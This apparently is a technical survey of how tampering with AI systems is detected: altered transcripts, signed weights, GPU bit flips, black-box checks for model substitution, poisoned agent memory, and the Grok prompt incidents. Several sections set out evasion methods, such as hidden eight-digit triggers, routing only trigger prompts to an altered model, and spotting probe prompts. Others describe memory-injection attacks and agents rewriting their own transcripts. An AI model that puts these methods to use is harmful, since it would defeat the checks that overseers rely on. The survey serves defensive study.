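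Experimenters can avoid the problem of how to word a question by not asking one. However, when Cetoli's test replaced every "the" with another word, fewer than 0.1% of answers stated that someone had substituted a word. Models that remarked on the odd word usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typing error, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. Most answers became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word. The judges didn't assess unaltered answers, so the rate of false remarks is unknown, though ordinary answers would seldom contain a complaint about a word like "scarf". Wang and colleagues also found that models almost never objected to a replaced reply when asked only to continue, and that only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

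A tester who can see the model's probabilities can measure its reaction without relying on what it writes. A word's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that word beforehand. In Cetoli's test, surprisal rose after the substitutions in all 19 models, including those that rarely mentioned them. This doesn't show that the models recognised tampering, since any strange text makes the next words harder to predict.

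Asvin G. and Lindsey found a related signal that is more specific to authorship. Each of five models was more certain about the next word when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. The difference was practically absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The signal is an average over many words, so a single altered digit would barely affect it. The models' stated verdict didn't depend on this signal either. Changing only the activations linked to surprise and uncertainty left the verdict the same, while changing the remaining activations was enough to reverse it.

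### Using a model's report when there is no reference

If nobody stored a digest, log or second account before the alteration, a model's own report may be one of the few leads available. An auditor can estimate how informative that report is with the same odds calculation used for any alarm. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone replaced an earlier reply. Suppose the model flags 9% of such replacements, as Opus 4.5 did, and falsely flags 1% of unaltered replies. A flag would raise the auditor's estimate from 10% to 50%, while the absence of one would lower it only to about 9%. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but its absence is almost no evidence that the reply is unaltered.

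The auditor can improve the test by letting the model reason, asking it to point to the passage it thinks was altered, and including known genuine transcripts from the same harness to measure false alarms. If the provider has since replaced the model, the new one didn't write the text and can only judge it as an outside reader. The auditor still has to compare any passage the model identifies with evidence from elsewhere, such as the storage system's record of which backups disappeared.

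Such a report can't replace a stored reference. The model can still judge only whether the text is plausible, and 90 days is at least as plausible as 9. A digest stored on another machine doesn't depend on the transcript or the model's cache. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend using an independent safeguard to screen for harmful output instead of relying on the model to report its own compromised answers.

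## Experiments on altered model weights and served models

A digest of a model's weight file doesn't cover the loaded copy that produces the answers, and that copy is often on another company's machines. Researchers have therefore tested checks of the loaded copy and checks that use only the model's answers.

### What a signed weight file covers

A published model is usually a collection of files, including the weights, a configuration and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign these files together, developed at the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher lists every file with its digest, signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file. A user verifies the signature, recomputes the digests and compares them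 with the list. Because one signature covers the whole list, this check detects when someone has combined genuine weights with a genuine tokenizer from another release, which separate signatures for each file would miss.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing models as early as possible, since an insider could alter the weights between training and publication. It also recommends that users verify the files after downloading them and ideally again just before loading them into memory. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

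The user also has to know whose signature to expect. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular email identity and to exclude from the check two paths used by the version-control program Git. Someone could change the contents of those paths without failing the check, which is harmless only if the serving program loads nothing from them. A stolen or misused signing key is a bigger risk. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces a signing tool with "transparent signatures". A public log records each signature, so a publisher can look for ones it didn't make.

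CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model seems right for users who download the files and check them. But it is wrong when the distributor runs the model itself and returns only answers, because the customer has no files to check.

A valid signature doesn't cover the copy of the model loaded into memory, and remote attestation of the loading program doesn't rule out later faults in that copy. The signature also leaves out most serving settings, such as the system prompt, the randomness of word choice, and the software that decides which model answers a request. A change to any of these settings can change the answers while every digest still matches.

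Approved conversions can cause false alarms. Quantisation, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory, rewrites nearly all of the weight data, so the digests no longer match even though nobody has tampered with the model. CoSAI wants whoever converts a model to sign the result. The new signature identifies who made the conversion but doesn't show that they made it faithfully. If the conversion program always gives the same output for the same input, an auditor can repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare digests. Otherwise the auditor has to compare how the two versions behave.

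### Faults in the loaded weights

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed that a program sharing a graphics processor (GPU) with a model can flip single bits of the model's weights in the GPU's memory without changing the file on disk. They tested five image-recognition models on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, with its error correction switched off. They made 50 attempts with each of four different bit flips, so that the flip landed on a different weight each time.

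For two of the flips, the worst attempt cut the models' average accuracy from 71.26% to less than 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. For the other two flips, even the worst attempt left the average at 71.24%.

The difference comes from the flipped bit's position in the number. Each weight was a 16-bit number in which five bits set the scale. Changing the highest of those five from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The two harmless flips each changed a weight by at most about 6%.

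An intruder trying to stay hidden would need to make a selective change, because users would soon notice a model that gets everything wrong. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used bit flips to plant hidden triggers in models. Language models are also vulnerable to small numbers of faults. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack on GPT-2, an early language model, that changed one bit in each of 10 to 128 weights and caused a 73% loss of accuracy.

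### What error correction and repeated checks detect

GPUs like the A6000 can store extra bits for correcting memory errors. One extra byte protects every 16 bytes of data. The hardware can repair one flipped bit in that group and detect two, but three flipped bits can look like a different single-bit error, which the hardware then repairs wrongly. In the *GPUHammer* tests, this protection used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It would have stopped the faults in that study, and NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence.

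Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found that error correction isn't enough protection against bit flips. With error correction off, they produced up to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as the earlier study. Across four GPU models, they found 387 double flips, which error correction would have detected but not repaired, and two triple flips, which it would have missed. They then switched error correction on in an A6000. About once an hour, it detected an error it couldn't repair, which made the GPU unusable until a reset. On a cloud service, recovery can take up to 20 minutes.

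The GPU also kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double flip, and a program could use the corrupted data during that time. Lin and colleagues used such errors to gain full control of the machine even with error correction on. Three earlier attacks had gained full control with error correction off. A memory fault can therefore give an intruder control of any checker on the same machine.

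These results mainly concern workstation GPUs. The *GPUHammer* tests found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, although a stronger attack might produce some. An operator can also watch the GPU's count of corrected errors and investigate any sudden rise before two or three flips occur together.

Software can also check the loaded weights repeatedly. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes a program that compares values computed from a running language model with stored reference values. The program detected up to 99% of single-bit faults and nearly all faults of more than two bits, and it slowed the model by about 1% to 7.7%. It could also restore up to 50 altered weights in a layer without reloading the model. Unlike the hardware's error correction, it can catch a triple flip, but only at the next check, and the model may give wrong answers before then.

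An exact digest would find every single-bit fault, but the checker would have to read all the weights each time, which is 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights. The method in *BitFlipScope* can locate the exact weight and bit if the owner has kept a clean copy of the model. Otherwise, it can only narrow the fault down to a block, which is a group of layers.

### Comparing answers from outside

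A customer who sees only a model's answers can store some of them, send the same prompts again later, and compare the answers. *VerIDeep* (2018) is an early version of this idea for customers who upload their own model to a cloud service. The customer uses the correct model to build test inputs that can reveal changes ordinary inputs miss, because their outputs react strongly to small changes in the weights. If one of these inputs later produces a different output, someone has probably changed the model. The method needs the correct weights at the start and works best if an unaltered model always gives the same output for the same input, which language models often don't.

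Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, dealt with varying answers by comparing two whole sets of them. One set comes from a trusted copy, or from the same service at an earlier date, and the other from the service today. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes

D = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

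If one unchanged model wrote both sets, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and compute D again. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a D as large as the original.

With 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test typically detected a quantised or watermarked model 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 as different from Meta's released weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 31 services running the released weights would produce only one or two flags, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. Each audit cost less than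 a dollar.

A tester who has the published weights can use fewer paid requests. *DiFR* (2025) describes an existing test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy. The test ranks the service's answer among the local ones by the probability the local model assigns to each. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally common over many prompts.

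### Token probabilities and near-ties

Some services return the model's probabilities for the next token as well as the token it chose. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to detect changes to a model. The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the logarithms of the highest probabilities. It does this ten times for each version of the model, averages the values for each token, and measures how much the averages differ between versions.

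The tests used 290 altered versions of five small models, with changes ranging from one step of additional training to the removal of most of the weights. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that a comparison with an altered model gets a higher score than a comparison between two unaltered copies. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | What the tester must be able to see | Requests for one new set of answers | AUC |
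|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens | 250 | 0.67 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | Multiple-choice answers | 1,000 | 0.88 |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | The first token of each answer | 15 | 0.90 |

Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its own study because many of these changes are much smaller than quantisation. The result for border inputs comes from a later experiment with nine models and a wider range of changes, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

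Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a large gateway returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the model's first choice. At the lowest randomness setting, an unaltered model sometimes gives one of these tokens and sometimes another. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same token.

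Their test stores 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later asks for three new answers to each. Running it every hour would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The next-best method that used only text cost $67 a year and had a slightly lower AUC. Between 73% and 78% of 131 commercial services had at least one border input.

### False alarms from ordinary serving

An unaltered model can give different probabilities for the same prompt. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Successive requests may also go to different kinds of hardware. Over two weeks, GPT-4.1's probabilities after the letter "x" kept fluctuating around their averages, so a checker that required an exact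 match would raise an alarm almost every time.

Averaging removes much of this noise, but not a steady difference in conditions. If the tester collects the reference on a quiet night and the new answers on a busy morning, the two sets may differ systematically even though the weights are the same. Frequent testing also produces many false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 a year for each service.

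Border inputs can also cause false alarms. With an exact two-way tie, three answers from an unaltered model will all be the same with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%. If the prompts behave independently, this happens for all five at once in about one in 1,024 tests, or eight or nine times a year with hourly testing.

For these reasons, Chauvin and colleagues set much stricter rules when they tested live services. With log-probability tracking, they reported a change only if the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes in more than four months of hourly requests to 189 services. With border inputs, they required the difference to last at least four days, and they found eight changes on 53 services in 23 days. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these eight, the replacement of a Mistral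 model by a larger one. Nobody knows how many of the other changes were real, or how many changes the researchers missed because the rules were so strict.

*API-TAIL* (2026) sets a stricter standard for tests that compare a service with published weights. A service counts as honest if any legitimate way of running the model could have produced its answers. A test's false-alarm rate must be at most 10% for every honest service in the evaluation, not just on average. This is fairer to providers, but it makes an intruder's change harder to detect if its effects fall within the range that legitimate settings produce.

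### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a change alters the answers to a fraction p of prompts, and the tester recognises every altered answer. The chance that n independent prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each prompt has a probability p of revealing the change, and p is 1%, then 300 prompts will all miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If p is one in 10,000, 300 prompts will miss it about 97% of the time, and the tester would need about 30,000 prompts to reduce that to 5%. These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If all 300 are questions about French history, for example, they may all miss a change that affects only answers about backups.

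An intruder can make p practically zero by altering the model so that it misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular eight-digit code. If each of 300 test prompts contains a random eight-digit code, the chance that at least one contains the right code is about three in a million. Ordinary prompts contain no such code, so they are even less likely to trigger the misbehavior.

Detection also takes more requests if the service sends only some of them to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) analyses this case. If the substitute gives certain answers much more often than the genuine model does, the number of requests needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute. If the rates are similar, it grows in proportion to 1/ε². Reducing the share from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies the number of requests needed by ten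 in the first case and by a hundred in the second.

The calculation for a rare trigger assumes that the change doesn't affect other prompts, but additional training usually changes many weights at once and can affect them. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code, their test detected the change more than half the time using prompts from Wikipedia. Training a model to respond to a hidden trigger might therefore also shift its probabilities after the letter "x". This is still a guess, because the altered versions used to test log-probability tracking included no hidden triggers.

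An intruder could also use LoRA, a training method that needs less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a single step of full training, and such changes were harder to detect with every method in that experiment. An intruder who controls the routing software can leave the original weights alone and send only the prompts with the trigger to an altered model. The original model then handles every other prompt exactly as before.

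### Inside and outside checkers

A checker inside the data centre can compare every byte of the model's weights with a reference copy. It finds a single altered weight whether or not any prompt would reveal the change, so a change that only a rare trigger activates is no harder to detect than one that breaks the model. The reference must match the exact version that the provider is running, including any quantisation. The checker is also only as trustworthy as the host it runs on.

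An outside tester doesn't share that host and tests the whole service, including settings and routing that a digest of the weights leaves out. But a provider, or an intruder on its machines, could recognise the test prompt "x" and send it to the old model while sending everything else to the new one. Chauvin and colleagues think providers would risk their reputations by doing this, but that risk wouldn't deter an intruder. A tester can make this harder by using new prompts that resemble ordinary requests, but must then collect a new reference for them. Checking only the first token may also miss changes that appear later in an answer, such as when a provider shortens its answers at busy times.

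Behaviour doesn't show who made a change either. A new model, a software update and an intruder's edit can all move the same probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these added that it makes changes regularly. An outside alarm would be far more useful if providers published a dated, signed notice of every planned change. An alarm without a matching notice would then be a good reason to compare the weights, the settings and the routing software with references held elsewhere.

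## Audits of deployed software and reports of real incidents

Dai and colleagues found no independently checkable record in any of the sixteen frameworks they audited. Two other 2026 studies examined how well popular agents protect the rest of their state. One mostly compared the agents' documentation and source code with a list of protections, and the other tested the agents by attacking them.

### Comparing agents with operating systems

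Li and colleagues took their 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. A list drawn from known attacks on agents would have left out protections that nobody in the field had thought about. The researchers looked for a counterpart to each mechanism in five products (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT) and in research published since 2022.

| Verdict | What it means | Mechanisms |
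|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but its protection depends on the model obeying an instruction or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists, but behaves too differently for the usual reasoning to apply | 14 |

Nine of these mechanisms also have a feature that is new to agents. A protection counted as enforced only if it covered every route, resisted tampering by the program it restrains, and was simple enough to verify. A system prompt instruction not to edit the agent's own memory meets none of these conditions.

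Eight of the mechanisms concern persistent state, and six of those are among the 65 that are missing. The agents had no way to make their configuration read-only, no review before the agent saves a note, and no limit on which tasks can read the note. They also had no general check on updates to notes, no way to roll notes back, and no deletion that removes every copy. The other two mechanisms, the saved transcript and the resume function, exist, but Li and colleagues rated them as mutated because the agent can rewrite its own audit record and resuming restores text without verifying it.

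The count of 65 is uncertain because Li and colleagues tested only 25 mechanisms by experiment, and 84 verdicts rest on their reading of how the products work. The experiments confirmed 16 verdicts, refined seven and changed two from missing to degraded. If the untested verdicts are wrong as often as the tested ones, about half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. Vendors may also have protections that they haven't documented.

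### What happens when a session resumes

Li and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in fresh containers without internet access. All three accepted a forged record as a user message, but only if it was in the transcript's own format. Each product loaded such a record in all eight runs, while the products ignored a record in the wrong format in all six runs. The harnesses therefore check a record's format but not its origin.

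In the overnight example, the intruder could leave the memory file alone and add a message to the transcript in which the owner seems to ask for nine-day retention. The memory file's digest would still match. To catch the change, the harness would have to compare the transcript, before loading it, with a reference from the end of the previous run, and none of the three products did this.

The agents can alter these files too. In the mode that skips approval prompts, Claude Code and Codex CLI both rewrote their own transcripts when told to. Gemini CLI did not, but only because a filter blocked the command because of its form. Codex CLI can have a second model review risky actions, but it saves the reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can write to, so an auditor can't be sure the saved verdict is the one the reviewer gave.

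Deleting a bad note from a memory file doesn't fully remove it. All three products loaded notes from memory files into the next session, so their text also ended up in the transcript. An owner who restores a clean memory file after an attack could bring the harmful text back by resuming an old session.

Li and colleagues found one check for changes made by someone else. Claude Code's file-writing tool does not write to a file that has changed since the agent read it. The corresponding tools in the other two products overwrote the newer version, and so did a shell command in all three. In all 99 valid runs with a real model, the model kept the other person's edit because it reread the file or only added to it. Claude Code's check works within a run and doesn't compare the file with how the last run left it.

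Li and colleagues told the vendors about these behaviours but don't regard them as exploits, since each one requires write access to the user's files. That is a fair way to rank security flaws, because someone with that access can do plenty of damage anyway. But an auditor starts by assuming that an intruder had this access, and the transcript is often the main evidence of what the intruder did with it.

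### Sixty attacks on persistent state

The second study, *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenClaw and two programs derived from it. It calls agents "Claw-like" if they run continuously on a user's computer with access to files, passwords and outside services. These agents store their memory, configuration and logs as plain files and don't check whether the files have been altered. They treat the memory and configuration as authoritative every time they start.

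Of the 406 attacks in the study, 60 concern persistent state. In 20 of them, the user asks the agent to process an email or document that contains a line such as "include secrets: true". The agent saves a summary to its memory, and the researchers restart it and test in a new conversation whether it now displays passwords. In ten others, an add-on writes a false "Operational Preferences" section directly into the memory file, or the section is already there when the test begins. In another 20, the agent saves real passwords to memory during ordinary work, without any false text. In the last ten, an add-on changes the configuration, for instance so that the agent runs commands without asking.

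Each test ran the real product in a fresh container with marked passwords. A program then searched the agent's outputs for the marks, so no model had to judge the result. The table shows the share of the 60 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
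| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |

All five models now have newer successors, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The comparison between products is more useful here. NemoClaw runs the agent's tools under a separate user account. SeClaw adds several defences, including a memory audit and snapshots that the owner can restore.

SeClaw's average attack success rate was about ten percentage points lower than OpenClaw's, but its memory protection contributed almost nothing to the difference. On the 50 attacks that involve memory, the average fell by only about one point. The configuration attacks account for nearly all the rest, because six of those ten attacks target settings that SeClaw doesn't have, and six attacks out of 60 is ten percentage points.

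Niu and colleagues seem too optimistic in arguing that hashing the memory files, or keeping them under version control, would cover all 50 memory attacks. In 40 of them the agent writes the entry itself, so the change is in-band and a digest taken after the write would match. Exact comparison could catch the other ten, which are direct writes and most resemble the deleted zero. Stopping all ten would have lowered the success rate on the memory attacks by up to 20 points. SeClaw therefore probably stopped few of them, although some models leaked more under SeClaw than under OpenClaw, which may hide part of the benefit. Niu and colleagues didn't switch the defences on and off one at a time, so they can't attribute the differences precisely to individual defences.

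### Changes to Grok's system prompt

The two best-documented unauthorised changes to a deployed AI system's instructions happened at xAI in 2025. Both affected the system prompt of its chatbot Grok while it was in ordinary use.

The first incident was in February. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok briefly censored certain sources. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*.

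The second came on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change violated its internal policies and circumvented its review process for prompts, but Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that the company didn't say who was responsible.

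Grok did not write either change, so neither was in-band. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the person made the May change through the usual release system without a review or by editing the live prompt directly. Comparing the live prompt with the last approved version would have detected the change in either case, provided the same person couldn't also replace the approved copy.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that such a comparison played a part. Users noticed the strange answers, and the problem was fixed within a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI didn't explain how the change initially went unnoticed.

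xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock. The reports differ on what that team adds to. heise online mentions existing automatic mechanisms for detecting changes, while Engadget describes automated systems that look for problems in Grok's answers. If Engadget is right, the team watches the bot's behaviour and not the prompt. It would probably notice another change as conspicuous as the one in May, but a change that affected only a few answers could last much longer.

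Publishing the prompts is potentially the most useful of the three. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI promised that the public could review them and comment on every change. A public copy with a dated history provides a reference that an insider would find hard to change unnoticed. However, outsiders can't see which prompt the servers load, so they can't compare it with the published version. xAI could do this by hashing the prompt each time a server loads it and raising an alarm if no published version matches.

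Two months later, lawmakers raised the promised checks in a letter to xAI about antisemitic answers from Grok (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). They asked what testing xAI completes before it releases an update and whether it had followed a different process on 14 May.

### Planted memories in Claude Code and ElizaOS

The best-known cases involving agents' memory are demonstrations by researchers. In one, which Cisco named MemoryTrap, its researchers got text into Claude Code's persistent memory and other places that the agent trusts for instructions. The text could then affect later sessions. Cisco researcher Idan Habler says in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that the problem has since been fixed. He warns that one bad entry can also reach other users and the helper agents that a main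 agent starts.

The interview leaves it unclear whether MemoryTrap was in-band, since Claude Code may have saved the text itself or other code may have written it. Cisco's researchers knew about the change because they made it, so the case offers little evidence of how an owner would discover such a change.

Habler recommends managing memory as strictly as passwords. Every entry would have a recorded origin, an expiry date and explicit authorisation, and software would scan entries when one agent passes them to another. These measures work better than a digest against in-band changes because they concern where the text came from. An expiry date would also limit the damage from an entry that nobody noticed. But someone who can edit the memory file directly could also change the recorded origin and date, unless a signature protects them.

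The memory change in the ElizaOS case was clearly in-band. ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that can handle cryptocurrency. In 2025, researchers at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation sent an ElizaOS agent a message containing false payment instructions, which the agent stored in its memory. When somebody later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. A digest comparison would not have detected the change, because the agent had saved the entry itself.

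### Why these reports don't give a rate

Nobody can work out from such cases how often outsiders alter AI systems' state. A change enters the public record only if someone notices it and someone discloses it. If N changes occur, people notice a share d of them, and a share p of those become public, the expected number of reports is

R = N × d × p.

Suppose there are two public cases. If people notice half of all changes and disclose half of the ones they notice, the likely total is about eight. If they notice 1% and disclose 10% of those, it is about 2,000. Both sets of assumptions fit the two reports equally well.

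Public cases are also unlikely to be typical. The May change to Grok caused odd answers to unrelated questions on a public website. By contrast, an agent that deletes backups older than nine days seems to be doing its job. The company may not find out until it needs an old backup, and even then it may blame a typing error.

Audits and demonstrations don't show how often real attackers alter agents' memory files. Niu and colleagues measured how often an attack succeeds when attempted, not how often people attempt it. They also cite a count of more than 1,184 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's official marketplace, which shows that real attackers are interested in these agents. The count doesn't show how many people installed the add-ons or how many memory files were altered as a result.

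A survey could estimate how often deployed agents undergo unauthorised changes. Researchers would take a random sample of working agents, store references for their state outside the owners' machines, then later compare each agent's state with its reference and investigate every unexplained difference. If 300 agents showed no unauthorised change over a month, the monthly rate would probably be below 1%. The survey would miss in-band changes and any reversed before the comparison.

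### A check that is off by default

Some products include a check of stored state. Dapr, an open-source runtime for applications made of many services, saves the history of each workflow and replays it to continue after an interruption. Version 1.18 can detect tampering with that history. This addresses the weakness Li and colleagues found when agents resume a session, but the feature is off by default. ElephantAgent compares the state before every request, but it is a research design rather than a product.

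### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they exist. Under a 2026 amendment, this requirement applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. An agent that only tidies a company's backups would probably fall outside both groups.

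A duty to record events doesn't by itself require a tamper-evident record. A harness that writes every event to an ordinary text file records events automatically, even though anyone with access to the disk can rewrite the file. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. This gives providers a reason to protect stored state, but it doesn't prescribe hash chains, outside copies or any other method. Zhao and colleagues also point out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

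Technical standards may supply the details that the general wording of Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves out. Standards bodies are still drafting guidance on logging, according to Zhao and colleagues. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems. If the EU formally recognises a European standard under the Act, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A clause on tamper-evidence in that standard could therefore have more practical effect than Article 12 itself.

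AIMS, a current Internet Engineering Task Force draft on agent authorisation, says that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". This requirement applies only to software that claims to follow the draft, and it creates no legal duty. A NIST draft on documenting AI covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to later work, so it offers little on an agent's memory, harness or transcripts.

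Zhao and colleagues note that even the AIMS draft, whose minimum fields include the action an agent requested, does not require the details that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could meet that minimum, and every link in its chain could verify, even if it recorded only that the agent asked to delete old backups and not that the limit was nine days.
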